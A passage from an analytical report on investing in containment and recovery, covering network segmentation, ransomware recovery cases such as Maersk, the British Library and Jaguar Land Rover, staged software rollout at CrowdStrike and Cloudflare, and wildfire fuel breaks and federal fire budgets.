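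Research with less commercial interest supports the claim that segmentation contains attacks more than the claim that it saves money. Dube cites earlier work in which simulated attacks stayed inside their segments, and *How segmented is my network?* describes a study that measured less successful lateral movement after firewalls were installed between zones. Dube also cites a recent review that found a lack of empirical studies on how segmentation performs in real organizations. The 33% and 35% adoption figures can't show that a company underinvests by its own standard without data on the probability of attack, the money saved and the cost of outages.

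The case is stronger for a few boundaries around the most valuable systems. Equifax could have kept its dispute website away from 48 unrelated databases without creating 1,000 zones. A single boundary requires far fewer decisions than microsegmentation everywhere, and it can prevent most of the harm if it is in the right place. The case is stronger still when harm to people outside the organization is counted, because much of the harm at Equifax fell on people whose data the company held, and patients in Ireland lost treatment.

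### What the rules require

Regulation already drives much of the spending on segmentation. In Cisco's 2025 survey, 55% of respondents named compliance as a reason for segmenting their networks, slightly more than the 52% who named containing breaches. Some organizations may therefore invest in containment mainly because a regulator or auditor expects it.

In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget explicitly required US federal agencies to "meaningfully isolate environments" so that an attacker who compromises one application can't easily move to others. In July 2025 CISA published guidance to help civilian agencies do this. The guidance is based on the assumption that breaches will happen and that network design must limit the damage. Other organizations can also choose to follow it.

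CISA recommends that an organization start with systems that are easy to separate and move on to the most critical ones once it has some experience, without prescribing a number of zones. This order makes an early outage less likely, but a project that stalls after its first stage may leave the most valuable systems unprotected. The organization could still meet a simple requirement to have segmentation. Akamai, which would gain from stricter rules, warns that a few broad zones may satisfy minimum compliance standards while still letting an intruder move widely.

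## Recovering from ransomware

Ransomware criminals often copy an organization's files before encrypting them, so that they can also threaten to publish them. Network segmentation can limit how many machines the criminals reach, but the victim still has to rebuild the ones they do reach. Most British businesses keep backups, which are only a first step towards rebuilding.

### What recovery takes

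Backups have to survive the attack. Attackers look for them before encrypting files, because a victim that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. If an ordinary administrator account can erase the backups, they are of little use once attackers control that account. *Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026), from the backup software vendor Veeam, advises keeping at least one isolated copy, using storage that resists tampering, and giving the backups separate administrators.

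Backups also have to be free of the attackers' tools. In the attack on Ireland's health service, eight weeks passed between the first malicious file and the ransomware, so a backup made in between could have contained them. Restoring an older backup is safer but loses more work, while a newer one takes longer to check.

Restoring backups requires working machines, but the attackers may have destroyed the old ones, or investigators may need them as evidence. It also requires a working login system, the central directory that checks passwords and controls access. Until the directory is running, staff can't get into most other systems. If the attackers controlled it, restoring it unchanged could let them back in.

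Systems also depend on one another. A warehouse program may be useless without the customer database, so somebody has to work out the order in which to restore them, preferably before the attack. A rehearsal shows whether that order works and how quickly staff can restore the systems.

Suppose a company has to rebuild 500 servers and its staff can manage 20 a day. Recovery takes 25 days, even if the recovery plan allows only five. To meet the plan, the staff would have to rebuild 100 a day, which might require more engineers, more automation or spare machines.

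The order in which staff restore servers matters almost as much as the pace. If 60 of the 500 servers run sales and production, and staff restore those first, the company can trade again after three days. If they restore servers in no particular order, the last of the 60 will almost certainly come back on day 24 or 25. Working out the order in advance takes little more than staff time.

Restoring servers faster costs more, but the company can estimate what the extra speed is worth. Doubling the pace to 40 servers a day would save 12.5 days. If each day of stoppage costs $1 million and such an attack has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the faster pace is worth up to $250,000 a year. To compare this with what the same money would save if spent on prevention, the company first needs to know how fast it can actually restore servers.

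### Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk and wrecked machines around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of the login system it needed to restore first.

According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired, Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that hold the login directory. Each controller copied its data to the others, so the company could lose several without harm, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Staff found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to England, so employees carried it there by plane.

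Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. That is 400 servers a day, twenty times the pace in the example above. Maersk put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million.

An offline copy of the login directory would have cost Maersk very little. If it cost $10,000 a year and would have saved $10 million in a disaster, it was worth buying as long as the yearly chance of such a disaster was above one in a thousand. Maersk is therefore a good example of underinvestment by its own standard. But the missing copy accounts for only part of the loss, because the machine in Ghana survived and most of the other servers still needed rebuilding.

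Greenberg also reported that Maersk had approved and budgeted for a security overhaul before the attack. Senior IT managers' bonuses didn't depend on it, and they never carried it out. The overhaul would have covered both software updates and network segmentation, so the bonuses discouraged both prevention and containment.

### The British Library, 2023

On 28 October 2023, a criminal group called Rhysida encrypted or destroyed many of the British Library's servers. The library had secure copies of its digital collections, but recovery was slow because of a "lack of viable infrastructure on which to restore" them, according to its own review, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024).

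The library took until December to confirm which backups had survived the attack. It then began rebuilding its infrastructure on equipment it had, luckily, already bought for a planned upgrade. It expected to finish the rebuild in mid-April 2024, more than five months after the attack, and only then to start restoring systems and data in phases.

The library could not restore several major programs in their old form, including the one that ran cataloguing and access to the collections. Some were too old for their makers to support, and others would not run on the new, more secure machines. When the library published its review in March 2024, readers could use only about half of the physical collection by volume and could not get items from the automated stores in Yorkshire. Finance and payroll, which ran on outside cloud services, kept working.

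*Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026), by Databarracks, a company that sells recovery services, puts the British Library's recovery cost at more than ten times the ransom demand. That doesn't mean the library should have paid, because a decryption key can't restore destroyed servers or make obsolete software run on new ones. The cost may also include upgrades the library would have bought anyway, since its board had set aside money for new infrastructure before the attack. The library's undated *Cyber-attack recovery update* describes the restoration of full service as unfinished.

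The British Library had neglected prevention too. In 2020 it introduced two-factor login for email and other cloud services but left out its own servers, citing practicality, cost and the effect on other projects. It recorded this as a risk but, by its own account, may have underestimated the consequences. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, concluded in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked two-factor login.

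In its lessons, the library recommends regularly practicing for the loss of all systems at once, as well as planning for the loss of individual ones. It also says organizations need to balance investment in security against investment in backup and recovery. This advice supports the complaint that recovery gets too little attention, though the library gave it in hindsight. In the same document, the library urges more investment in prevention, and replacing old software would have helped with both prevention and recovery.

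### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

A slow recovery can be expensive for both the victim and other companies. After an attack at the end of August 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its IT and stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit that classifies major cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organizations.

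The modelled estimate ranges from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It is based on information available by 17 October 2025, assumes that full production would return in early January 2026, and excludes losses abroad. In the model, JLR loses £108 million a week from the halt in UK manufacturing, or £540 million over five weeks.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre assumed that production then recovered steadily from 8 October to early January. Over those roughly twelve weeks, JLR would have lost about as much output as in six weeks of complete stoppage. At the same weekly cost, that is roughly £650 million, more than the halt itself cost, not counting any production made up later.

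Shortening the halt by one week would therefore have saved JLR about £108 million. If the chance of such an attack was 1% a year, a measure that reliably saved a week was worth about £1 million a year to the company. It was worth more to society, because suppliers also lost money, and some cut pay or laid off staff.

Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that on 29 September, Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was about to resume production after the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan. The state would cover most of the loan if JLR failed to repay it, according to the news site teiss. The guarantee could ease a cash shortage but not rebuild any systems. In RUSI's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025), the researcher Jamie MacColl says a repeat of the guarantee would be unusual because few companies' supply chains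 include so many voters in so many constituencies.

The length of the halt doesn't prove that JLR had prepared badly. Ashish Shrestha, then its security chief, said the team had taken its time to make sure the attackers could not strike again (Muncaster, 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). On 23 September, more than three weeks after the attack, JLR said it was still building its timeline for a phased restart (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). It may have lacked a ready plan, or it may have needed the time to investigate. The Cyber Monitoring Centre noted that unusually few technical details had become public.

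JLR may not have had the option of paying. A former FBI official and a former corporate security chief said nobody had demanded a ransom, and they took this as a sign of sabotage by Russia. Shrestha told Muncaster that the attackers had warned JLR against involving the police, and that his team never contacted them. The New York Times has linked Russian hackers to the attack, though the security site Lawfare is highly skeptical that the Russian government directed it. If an attacker wants destruction instead of money, a company can't rely on paying a ransom in place of being able to recover on its own.

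### How often victims recover

Most ransomware victims recover much faster than the British Library or JLR did. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,158 IT and security decision-makers at organizations hit by ransomware in the previous year. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted the survey for Sophos, which sells security products. The organizations had between 100 and 5,000 employees, so the survey leaves out companies the size of Maersk or JLR.

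Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. Of the organizations whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it and 48% paid the ransom. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of these victims did both, possibly because their backups weren't enough. Only 2% got no data back, but the survey question didn't cover how much data the others recovered.

| Year of survey | Used backups | Paid the ransom and got data back |
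|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 56% | 26% |
| 2021 | 57% | 32% |
| 2022 | 73% | 46% |
| 2023 | 70% | 46% |
| 2024 | 68% | 56% |
| 2025 | 54% | 49% |
| 2026 | 66% | 48% |

Backup use rose 12 points in the latest year, to 66%, and the share of victims who paid fell slightly, both signs of better recovery. Sophos suggests that organizations have renewed their investment in backups, but the rise could also mean that attackers damaged fewer of them. Sophos calls the 66% near-record, though three of the six earlier surveys found higher figures, and the share who paid is still almost twice that of 2020.

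Victims now pay less often partly because attackers succeed in encrypting data less often. In 2024, attackers encrypted data at 70% of the organizations they hit, and 56% of those paid, or about 39% of all victims. By the same calculation, 27% of all victims paid in 2026. If attackers had still encrypted data in 70% of cases in 2026, about 34% of all victims would have paid. Better prevention and detection therefore probably account for more than half of the fall, and recovery and a greater reluctance to pay contribute to the rest.

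The average cost of recovery was $1.7 million, not counting any ransom. The median was $375,000, so a minority of very expensive attacks pulled up the average. Both figures include victims that stopped the attack before it encrypted anything. Just over half of all victims recovered within a week and 83% within a month, while 3% took longer than three months. A company that plans for the typical attack could reasonably spend much less on recovery than one that plans for a case like the British Library's.

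In Veeam's survey of more than 900 security leaders, 90% were very or extremely confident that they could recover from a cyber incident within their target times. But among those hit by ransomware in the previous year, only 28% had recovered all the affected data, and 44% had recovered less than three quarters of it. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* puts the average share recovered at 72%.

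The contrast helps a backup company sell its products, but it doesn't measure overconfidence directly. The 90% covers all respondents, including many who had not suffered an attack, while the 28% covers only victims. The first question is also about speed, and the second is about completeness. A company could restart every important system on time but never recover some old files that nobody needs. Veeam accepts that the measures are not identical. A better test would compare each organization's expected recovery, recorded before an attack, with its actual recovery.

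Still, other evidence suggests that many organizations don't know what they can restore. Only 57% of Veeam's respondents said they tracked restore and recovery testing. At one large company, board members joined the end of a rehearsal and asked, "Wait, we don't have the ability to recover?" The company did lack that ability. The board hadn't known, so it evidently hadn't made an informed decision to save money on recovery. The company has since invested in backup storage that attackers can't alter.

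Veeam found that 40% of organizations with growing security budgets had recovered all their data, compared with 16% of the rest. Veeam warns that this is only a correlation. Companies with growing budgets may be better run in other ways, and some may have raised their budgets because of the attack.

### Why recovery attracts money

Organizations have a stronger self-interest in paying to contain ransomware than data theft, because much of the harm from a theft like the one at Equifax falls on outsiders. An organization that can't open its own files loses sales and pays staff who can't work. It also receives a ransom demand, and the median demand in the Sophos survey was $698,000. A manager asking for better backups can compare that figure with their cost.

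Managers may also have a personal reason to prepare for recovery. Sophos found that 21% of victims whose data was encrypted had replaced the leadership of their IT or security team as a result. But a manager can reduce that risk by paying quickly, so the option to pay a ransom can weaken the case for preparing. The pressure to pay seems to vary with the kind of service. In local and state government, 72% of victims with encrypted data paid, compared with 32% in retail.

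Insurers commonly ask applicants whether they keep backups offline and have tested restoring from them, and whether they use preventive measures such as two-factor login. Veeam, which sells backup software and so benefits from the claim, reports that insurers increasingly want measured results as well as a signed statement. These demands encourage spending on recovery, at least among companies that want insurance, but insurance can also weaken the incentive to avoid losses.

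Some regulators now require organizations to test whether they can recover. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test recovery plans for systems that support critical functions at least once a year, and to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. When they restore data on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones. New York's financial regulator requires the firms it supervises to test every year whether they can restore critical data and systems from backups.

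These rules address the weakness at the British Library and Maersk better than a rule requiring only backups would. A yearly test may still be too easy. A bank can restore one database on a quiet weekend without learning whether it could rebuild its login system and 500 servers together. Realistic tests take skilled staff away from other work and may interrupt the business. Security leaders told Veeam that such pressures limit how often and how realistically they test. A smaller test may be sensible for a system whose loss would do little harm.

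### Stolen data

Backups let a company restore its files, but a criminal who stole the data still has a copy. In the Sophos survey, attackers both encrypted and stole data in 16% of cases, and in another 2% they demanded a ransom without encrypting anything. An organization may pay to keep its data off the internet, but it has to trust the criminals to delete their copy.

Attackers stole about 600 gigabytes of data from the British Library, including personal data about staff and users. When it became clear the library would not pay, they offered the data for auction and then dumped it online. The library's old software had made the theft worse because staff had to move data between programs by hand, which left multiple copies on the network.

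Measures that limit the harm from theft have to be in place before attackers copy anything. The library believes strong encryption protected its unedited copy of the electoral roll. The attackers got no credit card numbers because the library did not allow anyone to store them on its network.

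## Software changes sent to every machine at once

Even without an attacker, a software supplier can stop millions of machines within minutes by sending a faulty change to every customer at once. The security company CrowdStrike did this in July 2024, and Cloudflare, which also sells protection against attacks, had similar failures twice in late 2025.

### Testing and staged rollout

Testing before release is prevention because engineers can find and fix mistakes before customers receive the change. Staged rollout, which sends a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if those stay healthy, is containment. It reduces the number of machines a faulty change reaches but doesn't make the change less likely to be faulty.

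A supplier might release a software change first to its own staff, then to 1% of customers, then to 10%, and then to everyone else. After each stage, it watches for crashes, errors or machines that have stopped reporting. If there are too many, an automatic system halts the rollout and restores the previous version.

Staging can't catch every fault. A bug that appears only on the last day of the month will usually pass through every stage of a rollout that takes two hours. Automatic reversal works only if the machine still runs well enough to accept the older version.

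### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released files of detection rules without these stages so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

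CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the early rules, and the rules in all 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that needed a specific value in the 21st field. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

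CrowdStrike checked the file before releasing it, but its checking program, the Content Validator, was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so it approved the rule. CrowdStrike relied on that approval, a stress test from March, and the success of four earlier rules of the same type. It has since started testing every new rule individually.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but those that had already crashed still needed repair. Ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

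If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and then stopped, the crash would have affected

0.01 × 8,500,000 = 85,000 machines

and the other 8.4 million would have kept running. This assumes that the crashes would have shown up before the next stage. They probably would have, since a machine crashed the next time Windows reported a particular kind of routine activity to Falcon. The rule's purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a short wait would have cost little.

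CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the miscount and added the missing tests. Both prevention and containment had failed. CrowdStrike had tried to prevent faulty rules, but it had no staged rollout to limit the damage from one.

### Cloudflare, 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors through data centers in hundreds of cities, and blocks attacks on the way. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company released new software first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and reversed it automatically if anything went wrong. But configuration changes, which alter the settings of software already running, reached 90% of servers within seconds.

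On 18 November 2025, a configuration file stopped most of Cloudflare's core traffic. The file lists the traits that Cloudflare uses to tell automated visitors from people. It normally contained about 60, and the software that read it had room for 200. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit, which crashed the software (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage affected many services, including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most core traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

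Cloudflare had been making the database change gradually, which at first made the problem harder to diagnose. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was good or bad depending on whether the query ran on an updated part of the database. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Changing the database gradually didn't contain the failure because each new file still went to every machine at once.

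The outage on 5 December began with an urgent fix to protect customers against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed (2025). The fix let Cloudflare's firewall inspect more of each request, and engineers released it in stages. They then found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger requests. Cloudflare (2025) says its engineers turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, which for about 25 minutes affected customers accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

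Engineers turned the tool off everywhere at once, and the need to outpace attackers doesn't explain why. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, and the urgent fix itself was going out in stages. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, so they evidently used the fast method even when speed didn't matter.

After the November outage, Cloudflare told customers that it would stop single updates from causing such widespread harm. It hadn't finished the work by 5 December, but seventeen days is a short time for a project of that size, so the delay alone is weak evidence of neglect.

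### The "Fail Small" program

On 19 December, Cloudflare announced a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. It planned to finish by the end of March 2026 and reported completion that spring, after what it called "two and a bit quarters".

Its central product was Snapstone, an internal tool that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it if the machines that received it develop problems. Teams can use Snapstone for anything from a data file to a single on-off setting.

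Cloudflare also changed its machines so that, where possible, they keep the last good configuration when they receive one they can't use. With November's oversized file, they would have gone on using the previous list of traits. If no good configuration is available, each service is preset either to let traffic through with reduced functions or to block it. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through, which may admit some unwanted bots but keeps customers' websites working.

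Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network, has a copy that handles only free customers, and new versions go there first. Free customers therefore bear more of the risk of a faulty change than the largest paying ones. Even with this staging, Cloudflare started more than 50 Workers releases in one week.

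Emergency access had been another weakness. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage can lock engineers out of the tools they need to end it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. The company built backup routes for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

The program also included prevention. Cloudflare wrote down its coding rules and now uses AI reviewers to flag code that breaks them. The company says that enforcing these rules earlier would have kept the faulty code behind both outages from being released.

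### Why configuration had no stages

Cloudflare says that before Snapstone, staging a configuration change was "possible but difficult". It took "significant per-team effort", and teams didn't do it consistently. Software already had a shared system for staged releases, so teams had less to build themselves.

Containment can be worth paying for when teams share a tool, even if it isn't worth each team building its own. Suppose a company has 50 teams, and each team's configuration has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing an outage that costs the company $20 million. The expected loss is $40,000 a year per team, or $2 million across the company. If releasing changes in stages would prevent almost all of that loss but would cost each team $60,000 a year, no team should build its own system. A shared tool that costs $1 million a year plus $5,000 per team would cost $1.25 million and save the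 company about $750,000 a year after that expense. If nobody has the job of building the shared tool, the company can underinvest even though each team is right to refuse the work.

Cloudflare had known for years about the danger of sending changes everywhere at once. On 2 July 2019, a new firewall rule used up the processing power of its servers worldwide and disrupted service for 27 minutes. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019), then Cloudflare's chief technology officer, wrote that staff had reviewed, tested and approved the rule, but that the procedure let even non-emergency rules go out worldwide without stages. He said the company would start releasing firewall rules in stages. He also wrote that engineers had trouble reaching their own tools and had little practice with the emergency route. Engineers had similar problems in 2025.

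On 14 July 2025, another configuration change that skipped the stages caused a 62-minute outage of 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet addresses. Cloudflare (2025) then promised to replace the old system that caused the outage with one that supports staged changes. This promise and the earlier one covered particular kinds of configuration, and other kinds caused the outages in November and December.

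Replacing old systems is also work that few engineers want. *Cloudflare and the infinite sadness of migrations* (2025), a Surfing Complexity blog post about the July outage, says that "nobody's clamoring for the title of migration engineer" and that people prefer new projects.

Cloudflare's history supports the claim of underinvestment more strongly than the adoption rates for network segmentation do. The company used staged rollout for software every day, had described the danger of configuration changes in 2019, and built a general tool within about seven months once it prioritized the work. It probably underinvested by its own standard, and the gap was in containment, since the 2019 rule had passed review and testing. Cloudflare hasn't published the costs of the program or the outages, so outsiders can't do the full calculation. It also gave the explanation about effort only after the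 outages, though its statements from 2019 and July 2025 came before them.

### When speed is worth the risk

Delaying a security fix can leave customers exposed. Graham-Cumming gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. In May 2019, attempts to exploit it rose sharply soon after the announcement. Cloudflare could protect customers who hadn't yet updated SharePoint, but only if its rule reached them quickly, and its staged software releases could take hours or days.

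Suppose 1 update in 10,000 would cause an outage costing the supplier and its customers $500 million. Sending an update to everyone at once then has an expected loss of $50,000. Trying it first on 1% of customers for ten minutes cuts that to $500 if the fault shows up in that time, so the wait is worth up to $49,500. If the update protects against an attack that nobody has used yet, waiting ten minutes costs almost nothing. But if criminals are breaking into 100 customers an hour, at a cost of $10,000 each, and the update would stop them, making 99% of customers wait costs about $165,000, so the supplier should send it to everyone immediately.

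Cloudflare's outages suggest that ten minutes would often be enough. The table gives the time from the first disruption to the first automatic alert.

| Change that caused the outage | Time to first alert | Length of main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule, July 2019 | 3 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Address settings for 1.1.1.1, July 2025 | 9 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Bot-detection file, November 2025 | 3 minutes | About 3 hours |
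| Turning off the test tool, December 2025 | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

These alerts came when the failures were already widespread. Errors affecting only 1% of traffic could go unnoticed in the network's totals, so the supplier would have to monitor that 1% separately.

When a security company has an outage, some customers will route traffic around its service to get back online, which can expose them to attack. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected firms, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

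Speed is therefore a better reason to keep an emergency route than to send every change to every machine at once. In 2019, Cloudflare planned to keep such a route for active attacks, and in its December 2025 plan it wrote that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

### Outages since December 2025

Part of the Fail Small program caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Cloudflare was automating the removal of internet address blocks that customers no longer wanted it to handle, a job staff had done by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new software should have requested a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but a bug made it request every block and begin deleting them. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure.

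The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 customer-owned blocks, or roughly 25%, before an engineer stopped it. The gradual pace, about 22 blocks a minute over 50 minutes, limited the harm. An automatic stop set at 1% of the blocks would have halted the program after about two minutes. Cloudflare has said it will add automatic stops for changes that happen too fast or too broadly.

Recovery took much longer than stopping the deletions, and the whole incident lasted more than six hours. Some customers could restore their own addresses through Cloudflare's website, but Laravel (2026), a company that hosts web applications, was locked out of that option and was offline for about three and a quarter hours. Cloudflare's new system for quickly restoring an earlier configuration was not yet in use, so the outage didn't test the finished program.

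Cloudflare published no report of another outage of its own between then and late October 2026. On 26 November, its customer dashboard and related tools partly failed, but stored web pages and security features kept working, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). The notice gave no cause, so a configuration change may not have been involved.

The quiet months after February are encouraging but weak evidence that the new system works, because Cloudflare had gone more than six years between its July 2019 outage and the next one that stopped most of its core traffic. A count of faulty changes stopped at their first stage would be better evidence.

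## Firebreaks and wildfire budgets

Wildfire agencies in the United States spend most of their money on response, which includes crews, engines and aircraft for fires that are already burning, rather than on prevention or containment. Their budgets therefore support the claim that organizations neglect containment, but not the claim that organizations prefer prevention.

### Four kinds of wildfire work

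Banning campfires in dry weather is prevention, but thinning a forest or clearing a strip of brush is containment, because it limits how far and how fiercely a fire burns. Hardening a building, for example with a fireproof roof and fine mesh over the vents, is also containment. Firefighting, which agencies call suppression, is response. People who debate wildfire policy often use "prevention" for everything done before a fire, including containment.

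Labels for wildfire spending can be misleading. UC Davis' *Forest Fuel Treatments Reduce Wildfire Spread, Prevent $2.8 Billion in Damage* reports the benefits of spending on "prevention", but the study it describes is about thinning and controlled burning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for Wildfire Management* (2025), the federal budget heading "preparedness" covers fire prevention along with detection, equipment and training, so it doesn't show how much the government spends on prevention alone.

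### How a fuel break works

Strictly speaking, a firebreak is a strip of bare ground. Forest managers more often make fuel breaks, which are wide strips or blocks with less vegetation, or less flammable vegetation, than the land around them. In a forest, crews cut small trees and brush and may burn the litter on the ground, but leave the large trees standing. In chaparral, the dense shrubland of southern California, they usually clear all the vegetation, and weedy grasses grow back.

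A fire that reaches the break has less to burn, so its flames are shorter and give off less heat. Firefighters can then work close to its edge. They may also burn off the vegetation between the break and the approaching fire so it runs out of fuel. The break also gives them access, since people can barely move through mature chaparral. If no firefighters come, the fire may burn through the grass or throw embers across the break.

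Syphard, Keeley and Brennan (2011), in *Comparing the role of fuel breaks across southern California national forests*, examined what happened when fires met fuel breaks. They mapped 641 fires that burned between 1980 and 2007 in four national forests, which together had about 4,000 kilometers of fuel breaks, and then interviewed firefighters who had been at the fires.

About 23% of the fires reached a fuel break. Depending on the forest, the fire stopped at the break in 22% to 47% of those encounters and crossed it in 29% to 65%. In the rest, the break held part of the fire or slowed it enough to help crews control it later.

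Almost none of the fires stopped without firefighters. In the three forests with enough cases for statistical analysis, only four did, three of them on ridgetops. Firefighter access was the only factor that directly improved the outcome in all three forests. Firebreaks in good condition also did better, mainly because crews could reach them in time.

These results are limited because firefighters judged the condition of each break from memory, sometimes years later, and the map left out the smallest fires, some of which may have stopped on their own. But the dependence on crews also appears in simulations. In *Configurations of fuel break networks influence landscape-level fire-risk in southern California*, breaks without crews sometimes increased the area burned.

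### Losses avoided per dollar

The largest study of real fuel treatments estimates that each dollar spent on them yields $3.73 in expected benefits. *Wildfire damages and the cost-effective role of forest fuel treatments*, by Strabo, Bryan and Reimer, covers 285 fires in 11 western states between 2017 and 2023, all of which burned into land where the US Forest Service had thinned trees or carried out controlled burns.

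Strabo and colleagues compared different directions within the same fire. Comparing treated land with untreated land would have been misleading, because the Forest Service tends to treat places where the danger is high. If a fire spread equally fast to the north and east until it met a treatment in the north, and then slowed only in the north, the treatment probably slowed it. As a check, they looked at places where the Forest Service had planned a treatment but never carried it out, and found that fires didn't slow down there.

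In an earlier draft, which has a slightly lower return of $3.42, a fire's chance of spreading to the next plot of land fell by 13.5 percentage points just after it met a treatment, and the effect disappeared by 2.5 kilometers. Where firefighters were also at work, the reduction was between 11 and 22 points for up to two kilometers. Where they weren't, it was about six points and lasted only half a kilometer.

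The draft also shows that the return depends heavily on whether a fire comes. Treatments that met a fire saved $39.35 per dollar, but a small treatment has only about a one in four chance of meeting a fire within ten years, and a large one about seven in ten. The lower figure of $3.42 accounts for the treatments that no fire reaches.

Much of the benefit goes to people far from the forest. Of the $2.8 billion in avoided losses, Grist reports that $1.39 billion came from less smoke, which harms health and productivity. Another $895 million, or about 32%, came from buildings saved, and $503 million came from lower carbon dioxide emissions. If buildings make up the same share of the expected return, a dollar of treatment saves only about $1.20 in buildings. A county that counted only its own houses could reasonably hesitate over work that is worthwhile for society.

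The estimate leaves out some harms, such as smoke from controlled burns, and some benefits, such as lower firefighting costs. However, *Do fuel treatments reduce wildfire suppression costs and property damages?*, which used five years of data from national forests, found that mechanical thinning reduced firefighting costs only in California.

A return of $3.73 suggests that the government underinvests in fuel treatment by society's standard, provided the next projects are about as good as the existing ones. Strabo and colleagues didn't estimate what the last dollar spent on firefighting saves, so the return doesn't show that money should move from firefighting to thinning. Fuel treatment and firefighting also make each other more valuable, since a fuel break is worth more when there are crews to use it. In the first section's example, by contrast, halving the probability of a failure halved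 the value of containment.

### Wind, embers and Los Angeles

Fuel breaks are least useful in the weather that causes the worst fires. Southern California's Santa Ana winds, which blow from the dry interior towards the coast, can push a fire across 10,000 hectares in a day or two. Crews may not reach the break in time, or may find it too dangerous to work there. Several fires often start at once, which leaves fewer crews for each.

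The Palisades and Eaton fires both started in the Los Angeles area on 7 January 2025, during a Santa Ana windstorm with hurricane-force gusts. They killed about 30 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. The wind carried embers across roads and cleared land into neighborhoods, where they ignited houses ahead of the main fire. Those houses then ignited the ones next to them. The wind also grounded water-dropping aircraft for part of the first night.

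A wider firebreak in the hills couldn't have stopped embers that had already blown over it. Hardened buildings still help in that situation, because an ember starts a fire only if it lands on something flammable, such as a wooden roof or dry plants against a wall. Most houses in the two burned areas were built before 2008, when California tightened its rules for new buildings in fire-prone places. Their owners would have had to pay to harden them, and part of the benefit would have gone to their neighbors.

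USGS's *The Built Environment Is More Influential Than Fuel Breaks* (2014), a summary of research on wind-driven chaparral fires, concludes that fuel treatments across the landscape are unlikely to affect risk much in extreme weather. It recommends managing where people build and how often fires start. In chaparral, favoring prevention over fuel breaks may be correct.

### Where the federal money goes

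Federal spending on suppression rose eighteenfold, from $240 million in 1985 to $4.4 billion in 2021, while consumer prices rose about two and a half times, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Federal Firefighting Costs (Suppression Only)*. Annual figures vary a lot with the weather, so the table uses averages. It compares suppression costs with the area that federal agencies treated by burning, thinning and other methods, from the Forest Service and Department of the Interior's *Summary of Federal Wildland Fire Fuels Management Accomplishments*.

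| Fiscal years | Average yearly suppression cost | Average area treated per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | $1.3 billion | 4.1 million acres |
| 2010–2014 | $1.5 billion | 3.5 million acres |
| 2015–2019 | $2.4 billion | 3.3 million acres |
| 2020–2021 | $3.3 billion | 3.7 million acres |

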